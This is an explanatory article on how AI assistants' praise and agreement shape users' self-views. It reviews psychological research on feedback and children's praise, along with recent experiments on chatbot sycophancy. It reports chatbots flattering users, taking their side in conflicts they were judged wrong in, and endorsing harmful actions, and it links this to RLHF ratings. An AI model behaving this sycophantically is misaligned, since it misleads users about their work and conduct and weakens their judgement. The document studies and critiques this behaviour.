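# How AI assistants affect the way users see themselves, and how to design them to protect it

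## What a self-concept is and how other people's responses change it

A self-concept is the set of beliefs a person holds about their own traits, abilities, looks and worth. Psychologists and sociologists have studied how these beliefs form for more than a century, and most accounts hold that people learn what they are like in large part from how others react to them. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now provide similar reactions when people ask them to judge their essays, photographs, quarrels and business plans. Researchers study how these judgments affect the self-concept and how developers could design assistants that do it less harm.

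Suppose a bookkeeper pastes her first short story into an assistant and asks whether it is any good. The story is competent for a beginner, with a strong opening and a muddled ending. A candid reply would describe it that way. A flattering reply would praise the story more than it deserves, calling it a stunning debut that is ready for the magazines. A comparative reply would rank her, perhaps above most first-time writers or below a published one. An assistant that simply offers its own rewrite invites her to make the comparison herself. An idealizing reply would focus on her more than the story, describing her as a born storyteller with a rare eye, which is roughly the person she hoped to be when she sat down to write. A single paragraph can combine several of these, and a comparison may be accurate.

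Several things about how she sees herself could change as a result. Her self-esteem, meaning how positively she evaluates herself overall, is only one part of her self-concept, and one short story may hardly affect it. Her self-efficacy, the belief that she can carry out a given task, might rise enough for her to start a second story while her self-esteem stays the same. Her calibration is how closely her view of her performance matches her actual performance. Flattery worsens it if she believes the flattery, unless she had been underrating herself. Self-concept clarity is how definite, consistent and stable her beliefs about herself are. Someone who feels like a writer on Monday and a fraud on Thursday has little of it, even if her view of herself is favourable on average. Researchers measure most of these with questionnaires. These narrow terms are useful because researchers use the broad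 term "the self" inconsistently. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on how people interact with computers, found six different framings of it, many of them vague.

Any of these beliefs may also change for an evening and then return to what it was. *Illusion and Well-Being* (Taylor and Brown, 1988), a much-cited review of research on self-perception, called this cognitive drift. A person who fails a test, or whose friend accuses them of insensitivity, may see themselves quite differently that day, but the episode fades among all the other evidence they have about themselves. Other psychologists of the period distinguished a "working" self-concept, which changes quickly depending on who the person is with, from a stable one, which does not. So a rating that the bookkeeper gives a minute after reading the reply may reflect her mood or her working self-concept, and be a poor guide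 to what she will believe in March. But drift depends on having other evidence, and if she consults the assistant every night and shows the stories to nobody else, most of her evidence comes from the assistant.

### Why assistants lean toward praise

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or affirm users whether or not it is warranted. It includes flattery and giving way when a user insists on a wrong answer. One important source is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In outline, people rate an assistant's replies or pick the better of two, and developers use those ratings to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how people will rate a reply. They then train the assistant to give replies that the reward model scores higher. If raters like hearing that their work is good, praise scores well, and the training makes the assistant more likely to give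 it.

*Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025), a philosophical chapter on self-tracking apps and chatbots, uses the phrase "programmed sycophancy". "Programmed" is a little strong, since the tendency can come from the ratings without any developer intending it or writing a rule that calls for flattery. The ratings also come too early to show whether a reply helped. The bookkeeper can judge immediately whether she enjoyed the reply, but whether it did her any good is a delayed outcome, which researchers measure days or months after the conversation. They could check whether she is still writing and how she took her first rejection.

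### How a response becomes a belief about oneself

The oldest account comes from the sociologist Charles Horton Cooley. *The Looking-Glass Self* (Cooley, 1902) divides the experience of being seen into three parts: we imagine how we appear to another person, we imagine how they judge that appearance, and we feel something about ourselves, such as pride or mortification. Cooley thought the mirror was a slightly misleading image, because a mirror shows only appearance and the feeling comes mostly from the imagined judgement. He wrote that we "always imagine, and in imagining share, the judgments of the other mind," so our feelings depend on whose judgement we imagine. People are ashamed to seem evasive in front of a straightforward man or cowardly in front of a brave one, and a man will boast to one acquaintance about a sharp deal that he would hide from another.

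Osler suggests that many users treat a chatbot as a "quasi-other", something like a person, while also crediting it with a machine's impartiality. If the bookkeeper imagines this kind of judge when she reads the assistant's reply, its flattery would persuade her more than a friend's, which she can put down to fondness.

In its simple form, the looking-glass account predicts that people's self-evaluations follow what others tell them. Shrauger and Schoeneman reviewed about fifty studies in 1979 and found little evidence that this happens consistently. Taylor and Brown report that the review did find a strong link between how people see themselves and how they *believe* others see them. That fits Cooley's wording, since he wrote of imagined judgements. But the same link would appear if people who like themselves assumed that everyone else does too. In that case, their self-concept would shape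 what they believe others think of them, rather than the other way around.

The philosopher George Herbert Mead widened the idea from one onlooker to a whole community. His example in *Mind Self and Society* (1934) is a baseball player, who can play his position only by keeping in mind what everyone else on the team will do. Mead argued that a child similarly takes over the attitudes of particular people toward it, and later organizes them into the attitude of the group as a whole, which he called the generalized other. A person with a full sense of self can look at their own conduct as people in general would. The bookkeeper, for example, can consider what readers would think of the story as well as what her brother thinks. An assistant trained on an enormous body of text can easily sound as if it speaks for readers in general, and Osler expects users to defer to chatbots partly because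 their datasets are so large. But the reply is still one system's output, including any bias the ratings introduced.

In his 1954 theory of social comparison, Leon Festinger proposed that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities because mistakes about either can be harmful. A runner can compare her time with other people's, but a poet has no such measure and depends heavily on what others think of the poems. Short stories are like poems in this respect, which is one reason the assistant's opinion could influence the bookkeeper more than it would a sprinter.

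Festinger also proposed a "unidirectional drive upward". Taylor and Lobel (1989), in *Social Comparison Activity Under Threat*, explain that most psychologists took this to mean that people strive to improve and to be better than those they compare themselves with. They add that the useful standard is often someone similar. A junior tennis player, for example, learns most from an opponent of the same age, experience and training. By that reasoning, the bookkeeper would learn far more about her progress by comparing herself with another beginner than with Chekhov.

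Comparison is upward when the other person seems better and downward when they seem worse. *A social comparison theory meta-analysis 60+ years on* (Gerber, Wheeler and Suls, 2018) pooled more than six decades of studies and found that the usual response is contrast, meaning that people rate themselves lower after a comparison with someone better and higher after one with someone worse. Researchers usually report such changes as an effect size, or *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. By convention, 0.2 is small. Where experimenters varied how participants stood relative to others, the estimates for self-rated ability ranged from −0.65 to −0.75, with the minus sign indicating contrast.

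In the opposite response, assimilation, a person's self-rating moves toward the better performer's, which is what people hope for from a role model. Gerber and colleagues found only weak assimilation, in experiments that first prompted participants to think about similarities. They also caution that few studies included a control group that made no comparison. Comparison with someone better won't necessarily lower a given person's self-rating. *The affective consequences of social comparison* (1990) reports two studies in which comparisons in either direction could leave people feeling better or worse about themselves. For example, a writer may see a stronger writer as proof that success is possible, or a weaker writer's rejection letter as a warning. Still, the average results suggest that an assistant that shows a user a superior example to inspire them will more often lower their opinion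 of their own ability. People seek such examples anyway. When participants could choose and were not under threat, they strongly preferred to compare themselves with someone better rather than someone worse.

Idealizing replies affect a different comparison, between the person and the person they want to be. Higgins (1987), in *Self-Discrepancy*, distinguished the actual self (the attributes someone believes you have) from the ideal self (those they would like you to have) and the ought self (those they think you have a duty to have). The "someone" may be you or a person who matters to you, such as a parent or closest friend, which gives six combinations. Self-concept usually means mainly your own view of your actual self, while the ideals and duties are guides that you try to match. Self-discrepancy most often means the gap between the actual and the ideal, but Higgins's theory depends on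 keeping the two kinds of guide apart. He linked falling short of an ideal to disappointment and sadness, because something good is missing, and falling short of a duty to fear and restlessness, because something bad is coming.

Higgins also distinguished between having a discrepancy and having it readily in mind. The bookkeeper may have wanted to be a writer for twenty years without thinking about it much. An assistant that tells her she is a born storyteller might close the gap by raising her view of what she is. It might equally remind her of the ideal and make her actual pages look worse by comparison. The theory allows for both, and only evidence about particular users could show which happens. It is also not obvious that an assistant could ever count as one of the people whose hopes for her she has adopted.

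The psychologist William Swann's work complicates all of this, because it treats people as choosing the responses they get. In Taylor and Brown's summary of it, people seek feedback that confirms what they already believe about themselves, work to correct others who have the wrong idea of them, and remember best what fits. The confirming feedback need not be pleasant. A woman who thinks of herself as shy may look for signs that others find her shy, and get them. So praise may slide off the users who seem to need it most. People examine feedback that contradicts their self-view more suspiciously, asking about the evaluator's motives and competence, and a bookkeeper convinced that she can't write may decide that the assistant says this to everyone. (She would have a point.)

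Most people, however, think fairly well of themselves, so feedback that confirms their self-concept is usually flattering too. Other people limit this by not confirming every claim. Osler's sister will happily agree that Osler was a bossy older sister, but would question the claim that she was a quiet one. Osler argues that a chatbot user can get around this check by prompting carefully and choosing what to disclose. The bookkeeper can leave out that two friends gave up halfway through the story, or ask again in a way that shows which answer is wanted.

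### Whether an inflated self-view does any harm

Taylor and Brown made the best-known case that people see themselves too favourably and benefit from it. If so, an assistant that reinforces a user's flattering self-view might be harmless or even kind. They assembled evidence that most people hold three "positive illusions": an overly good opinion of themselves, an exaggerated sense of control over events, and unrealistic optimism about their own future. This challenged the older view in clinical psychology that healthy people see themselves accurately. Part of the evidence was that most people rate themselves above the average person on desirable traits, which is known as the better-than-average effect. In addition, observers who watched students in a group task rated them less favourably than the students rated themselves. People with low self-esteem or moderate depression tended to have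 a more balanced view of themselves.

They then argued that the illusions help. People who hold them report more happiness, and confidence makes people work longer and harder, which sometimes brings about the success they expected. They acknowledged that much of this evidence was correlational. Some experimental evidence also supported the argument. Participants whom experimenters led to credit themselves for success and blame the task for failure felt better after both. But they also conceded that people need some contact with reality to learn anything, and that persistence can be wasted on a hopeless task.

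The psychologists Randall Colvin and Jack Block attacked the argument in 1994. Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, replied that the critics had concentrated on three pages that were meant only to show that illusions are common, with the case for their benefits coming later. The reply is fair within its limits, and it clarifies what the two sides disagree about. Showing that an illusion is common does not show that it benefits anyone. The better-than-average effect also cannot identify who is mistaken, because some of the people who rate themselves above average are right.

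Critics worried mainly that inflated self-views would harm people in the long run, by leading them to set goals they will miss, see no need to improve, and eventually lose friends by boasting. *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether inflated self-views help or harm people, using 299 samples covering 126,916 people. On the whole, people with inflated self-views were happier and less depressed. Studies that followed people over time had similar results, which counts against the critics' claim about the long run. The results for relationships with other people were mixed. Self-enhancers made a good impression on strangers, but had no such advantage among people who had known them for a long time. Those who overrated their competence in particular seemed capable but less warm.

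I would not be enough to stop there, because much depends on what the studies counted as inflation.

The cleanest measure of inflated self-perception compares a person's self-rating with an outside benchmark, such as a test score. Dufner and colleagues also included questionnaires on narcissism and on giving socially desirable answers, and they acknowledge that scores on these can reflect real ability as well as inflation. A woman who claims extraordinary leadership skills, for example, may have them. A year later, Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, still described the research as mixed and even contradictory.

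Even the favourable reading doesn't easily apply to assistants, because these studies concern illusions that people maintain for themselves while others sometimes contradict them. Taylor and Brown thought that people are already spared much criticism in everyday life, since others dislike giving feedback and mostly give the pleasant kind. Recurring criticism does get through, and they speculated that people deal with it by admitting to a few "pockets of incompetence", such as tennis or money. An assistant that praises every story adds to praise that was already generous, and it removes one of the places where the bookkeeper might have heard criticism of her endings often enough to work on them.

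### What there is to protect

Someone who sides with the critics will want to protect accuracy. By that standard, the assistant has done well if the bookkeeper's opinion of her story is close to a good editor's, which can mean raising her opinion as well as lowering it. If Taylor and Brown are right, some people will be less happy or give up sooner as a result.

Swann's findings and cognitive drift point to the importance of stability instead. People resist changes to their self-view, and it's hard to plan a year's work around a talent when your belief in it changes with each reply. The bookkeeper may be better off with a stable, slightly generous self-view than with an accurate one that she revises every night. But stability also preserves false beliefs, including the belief that she has no talent.

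A third aim is self-worth that doesn't depend on approval. Taylor and Brown argued that a good opinion of oneself helps most in adversity, and an opinion that depends on a new compliment every evening is unlikely to help then. Accurate replies don't solve this problem, because the bookkeeper could get only fair assessments and still be unable to finish a paragraph without asking for one. Osler, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes a similar shift in users of the language app Duolingo, who may start out valuing French but come to value praise from the app's cartoon bird instead.

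Both sides of the dispute over positive illusions ask whether a self-view is true or useful, but they overlook whether it is the person's own. Osler uses the philosopher Eleanor Byrne's term "narrative deference" for cases where one party gains authority over another's account of an experience central to her life story. *AI-Mediated Self* likewise lists agency and authorship among the things at risk. Protecting them means making sure the user's judgements remain her own. If the bookkeeper thinks her ending is muddled only because the assistant told her so, her calibration has improved, but she is no better at reading her own work. An assistant could ask what she thinks of the ending before giving its view, though she might well rate that reply lower than a compliment.

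## Experiments on praising children

The best-developed evidence on how praise changes people's view of themselves comes from research on children. Psychologists have changed a word or two of a compliment and watched what the child did next, and a few have followed the same families over time. They distinguish person praise, which is about the child ("You're so smart"), from process praise, which is about how the child did the task, such as the effort or the strategy. It would be person praise to tell the bookkeeper that she is a born storyteller, and process praise to tell her that she found a good way into the story.

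Praise of either kind can also be inflated. Researchers judge this by the wording alone, counting a compliment as inflated if it uses a word like "incredibly" or "perfect" and as modest if it says only "good" or "well done". Inflated praise is therefore not quite the same as flattery, because it can be accurate, as when a child's drawing is in fact incredibly beautiful.

### Praise for being smart and praise for working hard

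The best-known experiments are in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (Mueller and Dweck, 1998). In the first, 128 American fifth graders each spent four minutes on ten moderately difficult pattern puzzles. The experimenter told every child that they had done very well, whatever their score (the average was 5.2). She then told some children "You must be smart at these problems," told others "You must have worked hard at these problems," and said nothing more to the rest.

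Next, the children chose what kind of puzzle they would like to do later. Three of the four options offered an easy success or a chance to look smart, and the fourth offered a chance to learn a lot, even if they didn't look so smart. The children then tried a much harder set, and the experimenter told all of them that they had done a lot worse. They rated the puzzles, explained their failure, and finished with a third set about as hard as the first.

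| Measure | "Smart" | No further praise | "Worked hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose puzzles for doing well or looking smart | 67% | about half | 8% |
| Wanted to take the puzzles home, after failing (1 to 6) | 3.25 | 4.30 | 4.53 |
| Enjoyed the puzzles, after failing (1 to 6) | 4.11 | 4.52 | 4.89 |
| Change in score from first set to third | −0.92 | +0.13 | +1.21 |

The scores of the "smart" and "worked hard" groups differed by about 1.3 standard deviations, which is a very large effect for one sentence of praise. The "smart" group also blamed their failure less on lack of effort and more on lack of ability.

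The children praised for intelligence did not rate their performance any lower than the other children did. Mueller and Dweck concluded that the praise had changed what a score meant to them. Calling a child smart because of a good score teaches the child that scores measure intelligence, so the child then takes a bad score as a sign of low intelligence. When the researchers stopped a similar experiment before the children failed, the groups did not differ in enjoyment, persistence or the score they expected next time. A researcher who asked only how the children felt after the praise would therefore have missed the problem.

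In another experiment, the researchers asked 88 children to describe the puzzles to a child they didn't know in another state and to report their own scores. Of the children told they were smart, 38% exaggerated their score, compared with 13% of those told they had worked hard. Given a choice after failing, 86% of the "smart" group wanted to read other children's average scores rather than new strategies for the puzzles, compared with 23% of the "worked hard" group.

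Dweck later developed a theory of "mindsets", based on whether people believe intelligence is fixed or can grow, and it spread widely in schools. In *The Perils and Promises of Praise*, an article for the educators' association ASCD, she wrote that praising intelligence brings "a short burst of pride, followed by a long string of negative consequences."

Other researchers have had trouble finding those consequences. *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things* (Li and Bates, 2019) reports three studies with 624 Chinese children. The first followed the original procedure closely. The type of praise made a barely significant difference to scores after failure and no difference to the eight measures of motivation and blame. An earlier manuscript, *Does mindset affect children's ability, school achievement, or response to challenge?*, gives the difference in scores as 0.24 standard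 deviations, less than a fifth of the difference in the original study. In the second and third studies, praise had no effect on scores after failure.

The Chinese children found the first puzzles very easy, and most got all ten right, so the praise may have had no effect because it gave them little information. But Li and Bates also found no effect in the later studies, which used harder puzzles.

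Glerum and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of praise for effort versus praise for intelligence*, repeated Mueller and Dweck's procedure with 108 Dutch vocational students, who were 17 on average. Most students in both praise groups chose to learn something new, and the two groups did equally well after failing. Students praised for intelligence were more likely to blame lack of effort, the reverse of the 1998 result. Xing, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Ability and Effort Praise on Children's Failure Attribution*, studied 103 fifth graders and found that children praised for ability similarly tended to blame anything but ability. These children also did more self-handicapping (creating or claiming obstacles that can excuse a poor result). Perhaps some children who are called smart defend that label instead of concluding that they have lost it. The large harm that Mueller and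 Dweck reported looks unreliable, but a small one remains possible.

### Inflated praise and the children who get it

Work on inflated praise began with the question of who receives it. In *That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!* (2014), Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues asked 712 adults, mostly Dutch parents, to write down what they would say to six imaginary children who had made a drawing, solved a maths problem or played the piano. Three of the children were happy with themselves and three were not. The adults inflated 33% of their praise for the children who were unhappy with themselves and 18% for the others (*d* = 0.46).

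The researchers then filmed 114 parents at home as they gave their own children, aged 7 to 11, a dozen sums. In about five minutes, the average parent praised the child six times, and a quarter of that praise was inflated. Children with lower self-esteem got more inflated praise. The correlation was modest (*r* = −0.23), but it held when the researchers controlled for how many sums the child got right.

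The team then tested the effect on children at a science museum in Amsterdam, where 240 visitors aged 8 to 12 filled in a self-esteem questionnaire and copied Van Gogh's *Wild Roses*. Each child received a handwritten note from a professional painter, whom the team had invented. The note called the drawing "incredibly beautiful" or "beautiful", or gave no opinion. The children then chose four more figures to draw, knowing that they would make mistakes on the hard ones but learn a lot, and that they would avoid mistakes on the easy ones but not learn much.

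Hearing "incredibly beautiful" instead of "beautiful" led children with low self-esteem to choose fewer hard figures and children with high self-esteem to choose more, so praise made no difference on average. The interaction between praise and self-esteem was small, explaining about 4% of the variation in the children's choices. The harm was limited to children at least 1.3 standard deviations below the average in self-esteem, which is about one child in ten if self-esteem follows a normal curve.

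### Praise at home and self-esteem later

Brummelman, Nelemans and colleagues (2017) studied children's lasting beliefs about themselves, rather than their choice of drawings in a museum. In *When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates*, they observed 120 parents and their children, aged 7 to 11, and followed them over time. They tested whether inflated praise lowers self-esteem by setting standards that children cannot meet, or whether children believe the praise and become narcissistic, which means feeling superior to others and entitled to special treatment. Children whose parents inflated their praise had lower self-esteem later. They were also more narcissistic, but only if their self-esteem was high to begin with.

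This study was not an experiment, so it cannot establish that inflated praise lowers children's self-esteem. A child's low self-esteem can also affect how adults praise them, as the adults who wrote to imaginary children had already shown. And a parent who sees a child struggling at school may inflate their praise months before the child's self-esteem drops, without the praise causing the drop.

Parental overvaluation, which is broader than praise, is a parent's belief that their child is more special than other children and deserves more. For *Origins of narcissism in children* (2015), Brummelman and colleagues gave questionnaires to 565 children and their parents four times, six months apart. Overvaluation predicted later narcissism but not later self-esteem, which parental warmth predicted better. In a letter to the journal, *On overvaluing parental overvaluation*, Kealy and colleagues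 welcomed the study as a notable contribution to a subject with much theory and little systematic research. Still, parents and children share genes as well as a home, so children could inherit grandiosity rather than learn it from their parents.

The two studies together suggest that telling a child she is wonderful and making her feel loved have different effects, even if parents mean the same thing by both.

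### How a compliment could lower self-esteem

Brummelman and colleagues start from the idea that praise tells children what people expect of them. A girl who hears that she drew incredibly well may infer that she ought to do so again. She may then believe that her worth depends on meeting that standard. If her self-esteem is high, she is not very worried about failing and sees a hard drawing as a chance to show what she can do. If it is low, she expects to fall short and picks an easy drawing, where her shortcomings are unlikely to show. This protects her from failing but deprives her of practice that would have improved her drawing and given her a better reason to trust herself. Adults see that she still doubts herself and praise her more extravagantly.

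The middle steps of this account are mostly conjecture. The museum experiment measured which figures the children chose, but not whether they felt held to a standard, and the researchers left the condition of worth for later work. They did find evidence against two simpler explanations. Children with low self-esteem found the inflated note as sincere as the modest one, and they did not take it as a sign that the painter thought they had little ability. An earlier experiment by the same group gives the account some indirect support. In that experiment, praise for personal qualities made children feel ashamed when they later failed, especially those with low self-esteem. *The Praise Paradox* (Brummelman, Crocker and Bushman, 2016) reviews such findings and argues that person praise and inflated praise both tend to backfire in these children.

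If inflated praise adds pressure, children with low self-esteem should do worse after it than after no praise. *Parental praise and children's exploration* (Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij, 2022) tested something close to this with 202 children aged 8 to 12. The children copied a straight line in virtual reality without seeing what they drew, and learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. Halfway through, a parent told them through headphones that they had done well, that they had done incredibly well, or just that they were halfway. The researchers then measured how much the children varied their movements after a failure, since they had to try different movements to find one that worked.

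Modest praise led children with low self-esteem to explore more, while inflated praise had no detectable effect compared with no praise. The researchers suggested that these children may already have been so anxious with a parent watching that inflated praise could not make them more anxious. They may be right, but the case against inflated praise is still weaker than the title of the 2014 paper implies. For a child with low self-esteem, there is fairly good evidence that "you did well" is better than "you did incredibly well", but not that "you did incredibly well" is worse than no praise.

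### How far this applies to adults and chatbots

Each of these experiments used one compliment, whereas a person who consults an AI assistant every evening might get several a night. The researchers don't know whether the effect of praise builds up or wears off with repetition. If it builds up, the experiments understate the effect on such a user. If it wears off, the user may come to read "stunning" as "fine".

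Praise of the person is relevant to AI assistants too, because an assistant can write "you are a natural writer" as easily as a parent can say it. But a rule that assistants should praise effort instead of talent would rest on the part of this research that has replicated worst. Keeping praise modest has somewhat better support, mainly for people with low self-esteem, but modest praise made children with high self-esteem explore less.

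The Dutch adults inflated their praise when they knew that a child was unhappy with herself, and users often give assistants much the same information, for example by beginning with "I know this is terrible, but". *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper on sycophancy, describes assistants as mostly reactive, affirming a view or a feeling once the user has expressed it. Users can also ask for reassurance again if the first reply was lukewarm, which the children in the museum could not do with the painter.

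Parental authority does not carry over to AI assistants. A child depends on her parents, so she could plausibly come to see their approval as a condition of her worth. Du and colleagues point out that an assistant has no such fixed role, and that users may treat it as an expert in one message and a confidant in the next. This difference matters more for the long-term findings, which all come from parents, than for the museum experiment. In that experiment, the children knew the painter only from a video and a note, and his supposed expertise was enough to affect their choices.

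Age is a bigger obstacle. Brummelman and colleagues chose late childhood because children are then forming an overall opinion of themselves and starting to treat feedback as a standard to meet next time. They expected inflated praise to matter less through adulthood, as people rely less on what others think of them. It may still matter to some adults. The 2014 paper cites experiments by Joanne Wood and colleagues in which very high test scores made people with low self-esteem more afraid of failing in future.

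Adults also know that the source is a machine. An assistant will not be disappointed if the next story is worse, and a user who remembers this may feel no pressure to live up to its praise. Mueller and Dweck's fifth experiment suggests that the pressure need not come from the person who gave the praise. A second experimenter, who had not heard the praise, told the children they had done badly. Those who had been called smart still enjoyed the puzzles less than those who had been praised for effort (3.92 against 5.19 on the six-point scale). But each group had only about 15 children, and the praise had still come from a person.

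Praise can still affect people who know it is automatic. Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer pleased people even when they recognized that it was insincere. An adult might therefore enjoy an assistant's praise without feeling pressure to live up to it. The likelier harm would then be overconfidence, and the bookkeeper would send her story out too early instead of being afraid to write another.

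## What one conversation with a chatbot does to self-ratings

People responded to flattery from computers long before chatbots offered it. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. Some got praise they had reason to think was sincere, some got compliments they knew had nothing to do with their work, and some got only a plain acknowledgement. Compared with people who got the acknowledgement, those who got the empty compliments felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more. They responded much as people did to the praise that seemed sincere.

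In 1997, a programmer had to write the compliments in advance, but a modern chatbot can tailor one to whatever the user has just typed. It can also flatter users without complimenting them, by taking their side or leaving out the case against them. Several research teams have now tested how one flattering conversation with a chatbot affects the way people see themselves.

### Agreement about politics and ratings of one's own traits

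Some of the best evidence on how people rate their own traits comes from experiments mainly about politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 3,285 people had a short conversation with a chatbot.

In the first experiment reported in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate and affirm participants' views in one group, and to question their views and open them up to alternatives in another. The third group used GPT-4o without any special instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5, and the topics of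 abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones did the opposite. Although the conversations were about public policy, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves more favourably against the average person on desirable traits such as intelligence, empathy and kindness.

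The study's abstract calls the self-ratings of people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot "inflated", which suggests they were higher than those of people who had talked about pets. But the abstract doesn't name the comparison group, and people who had talked to a disagreeable chatbot rated themselves lower on the same traits. So part of the gap between the sycophantic and disagreeable groups comes from the disagreeable chatbot.

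The gap between the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbot groups can overstate the effect of flattery, because disagreement may lower self-ratings. Suppose people who talked about pets rated their intelligence at 65 out of 100 on average, people with a sycophantic chatbot at 67, and people with a disagreeable one at 60. The last two groups differ by seven points, but flattery accounts for only two of those points, so quoting the whole gap as its effect would exaggerate it more than threefold. The experiments are good evidence that people rate themselves higher after a chatbot agrees with them than after one disagrees, but weaker evidence that flattery alone raises self-ratings by much.

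These self-ratings improve on ordinary surveys of the better-than-average effect, which cannot identify who is mistaken. The researchers assigned people to chatbots at random, so the groups should have been about equally intelligent and kind, and a short chat about gun control is unlikely to have changed that. If the groups then rated themselves differently, people's opinions of themselves had changed but their traits had not.

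This still doesn't show which group rated itself most accurately. If the people who talked about pets were overrating themselves, as people often do, the disagreeable chatbot may have left its users with a more accurate view of themselves. But that would be mostly accidental, because losing an argument about immigration is poor evidence that you are less kind than you thought.

### One-sided facts and validation

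A chatbot that agrees with someone usually tells them their view is a good one and also gives facts that support it. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment, with 1,183 people and versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some of the sycophantic chatbots gave facts, while others only validated the participant. They split the disagreeable chatbots the same way.

The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's attitudes were, while validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation. This makes sense because someone who favours gun control and reads several new arguments for it has some reason to become more certain, provided they don't notice that the arguments against it are missing. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of one user asking if films are getting longer and another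 asking if they are getting shorter. A chatbot is likely to say yes to both. Each user may come away with true examples and more confidence, although they can't both be right.

The abstract reports this separation for political attitudes and enjoyment, but not for the trait ratings. People may have rated themselves more intelligent because the chatbot praised their reasoning. They may also have felt better informed after reading so many facts that supported their side, and counted that as intelligence. Developers would need a different remedy for each cause. Removing compliments would help with the first, but not with a reply that politely lists five reasons why the user is right and none why they might be wrong.

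Users are unlikely to correct for this themselves, because in these experiments people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Swann's work on unwelcome feedback would predict roughly this result. The result also fits Osler's suggestion that users think of chatbots as impartial because they are machines, although users seem to stop thinking so when the chatbot disagrees with them.

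A chatbot can also be sycophantic without being told to. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared a chatbot with a control group on 30 decision tasks. According to a language model's ratings, the baseline version of the chatbot tended to agree with participants and flatter them on every task.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

People also ask chatbots to judge their conduct, which is closer to their self-concept than their opinion of gun control is. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often chatbots approve of what users have done or plan to do.

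The researchers gave 11 models three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 requests for general advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a signature.

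On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. One poster could not find a bin in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree branch. The readers blamed the poster, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable.

The best-known result, that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a difference in percentage points, though it reads naturally as a relative increase. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it that way, as "49 percent more likely". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the counts for the general advice requests. Human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39.1% of their clear replies. The 11 models did so in between 77% and 94% of theirs, with an average of about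 87%, so the gap is about 48 percentage points. The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as the humans did, whereas a relative increase of 49% would have brought them to only 58%.

The Reddit posts confirm that the 49% is a gap in percentage points. According to Stanford University (2026), where most of the researchers work, the figure covers the general advice requests and the Reddit posts together. The researchers had picked Reddit posts that readers condemned, so the human rate there was 0%, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. The gaps of 48 points on one set and 51 on the other average about 49.

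The figure has other limits. "Clear replies" are the ones that explicitly endorse or reject the user's action. The researchers calculated the rate as

endorsing replies ÷ (endorsing replies + rejecting replies)

and left out replies that were neutral or endorsed the action only by implication. That removed about two-thirds of the human replies to the advice requests and between 57% and 86% of each model's. When the researchers counted every reply instead, most models still explicitly endorsed users more often than humans did, but two of the smaller ones, from Qwen and Mistral, did not.

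The human advice also came from highly rated Reddit comments and professional columnists. Strangers online can be blunt in ways a sister or colleague can't, and Taylor and Brown noted that people mostly get pleasant feedback from those around them. So the comparison doesn't show that a chatbot is 49 points more approving than the friend a user would otherwise have called. The researchers ran the models between March and August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

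### The conviction of being in the right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum. In one conflict, a man visiting his brother at Christmas tells their parents that his wife is six weeks pregnant. The brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and spends the rest of Christmas in tears. Participants read a reply that told the man either that he was not in the wrong and had handled things cautiously, or that he was in the wrong and had been inconsiderate.

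The third experiment used participants' own conflicts. The researchers looked for people who had been in a situation very similar to one of four examples, such as not inviting a sibling to a small party. Each participant then discussed their own case over eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to take the opposite view. Both versions were polite and empathic.

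Afterwards, participants rated how right or wrong their behaviour had been, from 1 to 7. They also rated whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change certain aspects of themselves. The researchers averaged these three ratings to measure willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows the average rating after the sycophantic reply minus the average after the critical one.

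| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The differences were smallest when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they had other evidence about what had happened and had already made up their minds. Their willingness to apologize changed by a modest half a point on a seven-point scale, but this was after only eight messages and concerned something they had actually done.

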